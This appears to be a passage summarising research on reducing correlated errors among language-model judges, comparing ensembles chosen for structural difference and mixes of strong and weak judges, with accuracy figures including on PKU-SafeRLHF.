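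Pairs of models with less structure in common were somewhat less likely to give the same wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Groups of five models chosen to differ in structure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than other equally capable groups. Differences in what the responses meant did not predict fewer shared errors after the researchers controlled for structure. The gain is modest, but choosing models this way doesn't require questions with known answers.

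Combining strong and weak models is another way to make errors less correlated, but it can lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six strong ones. By the formula for averages, this raised the independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 judges to 3.8. On the first set of answer pairs, the majority was right 91.5% of the time, up from 90.0% for the six strong judges but below the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved by themselves. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where those three were less accurate, the mixed group beat them by 71.3% to 68.0%.
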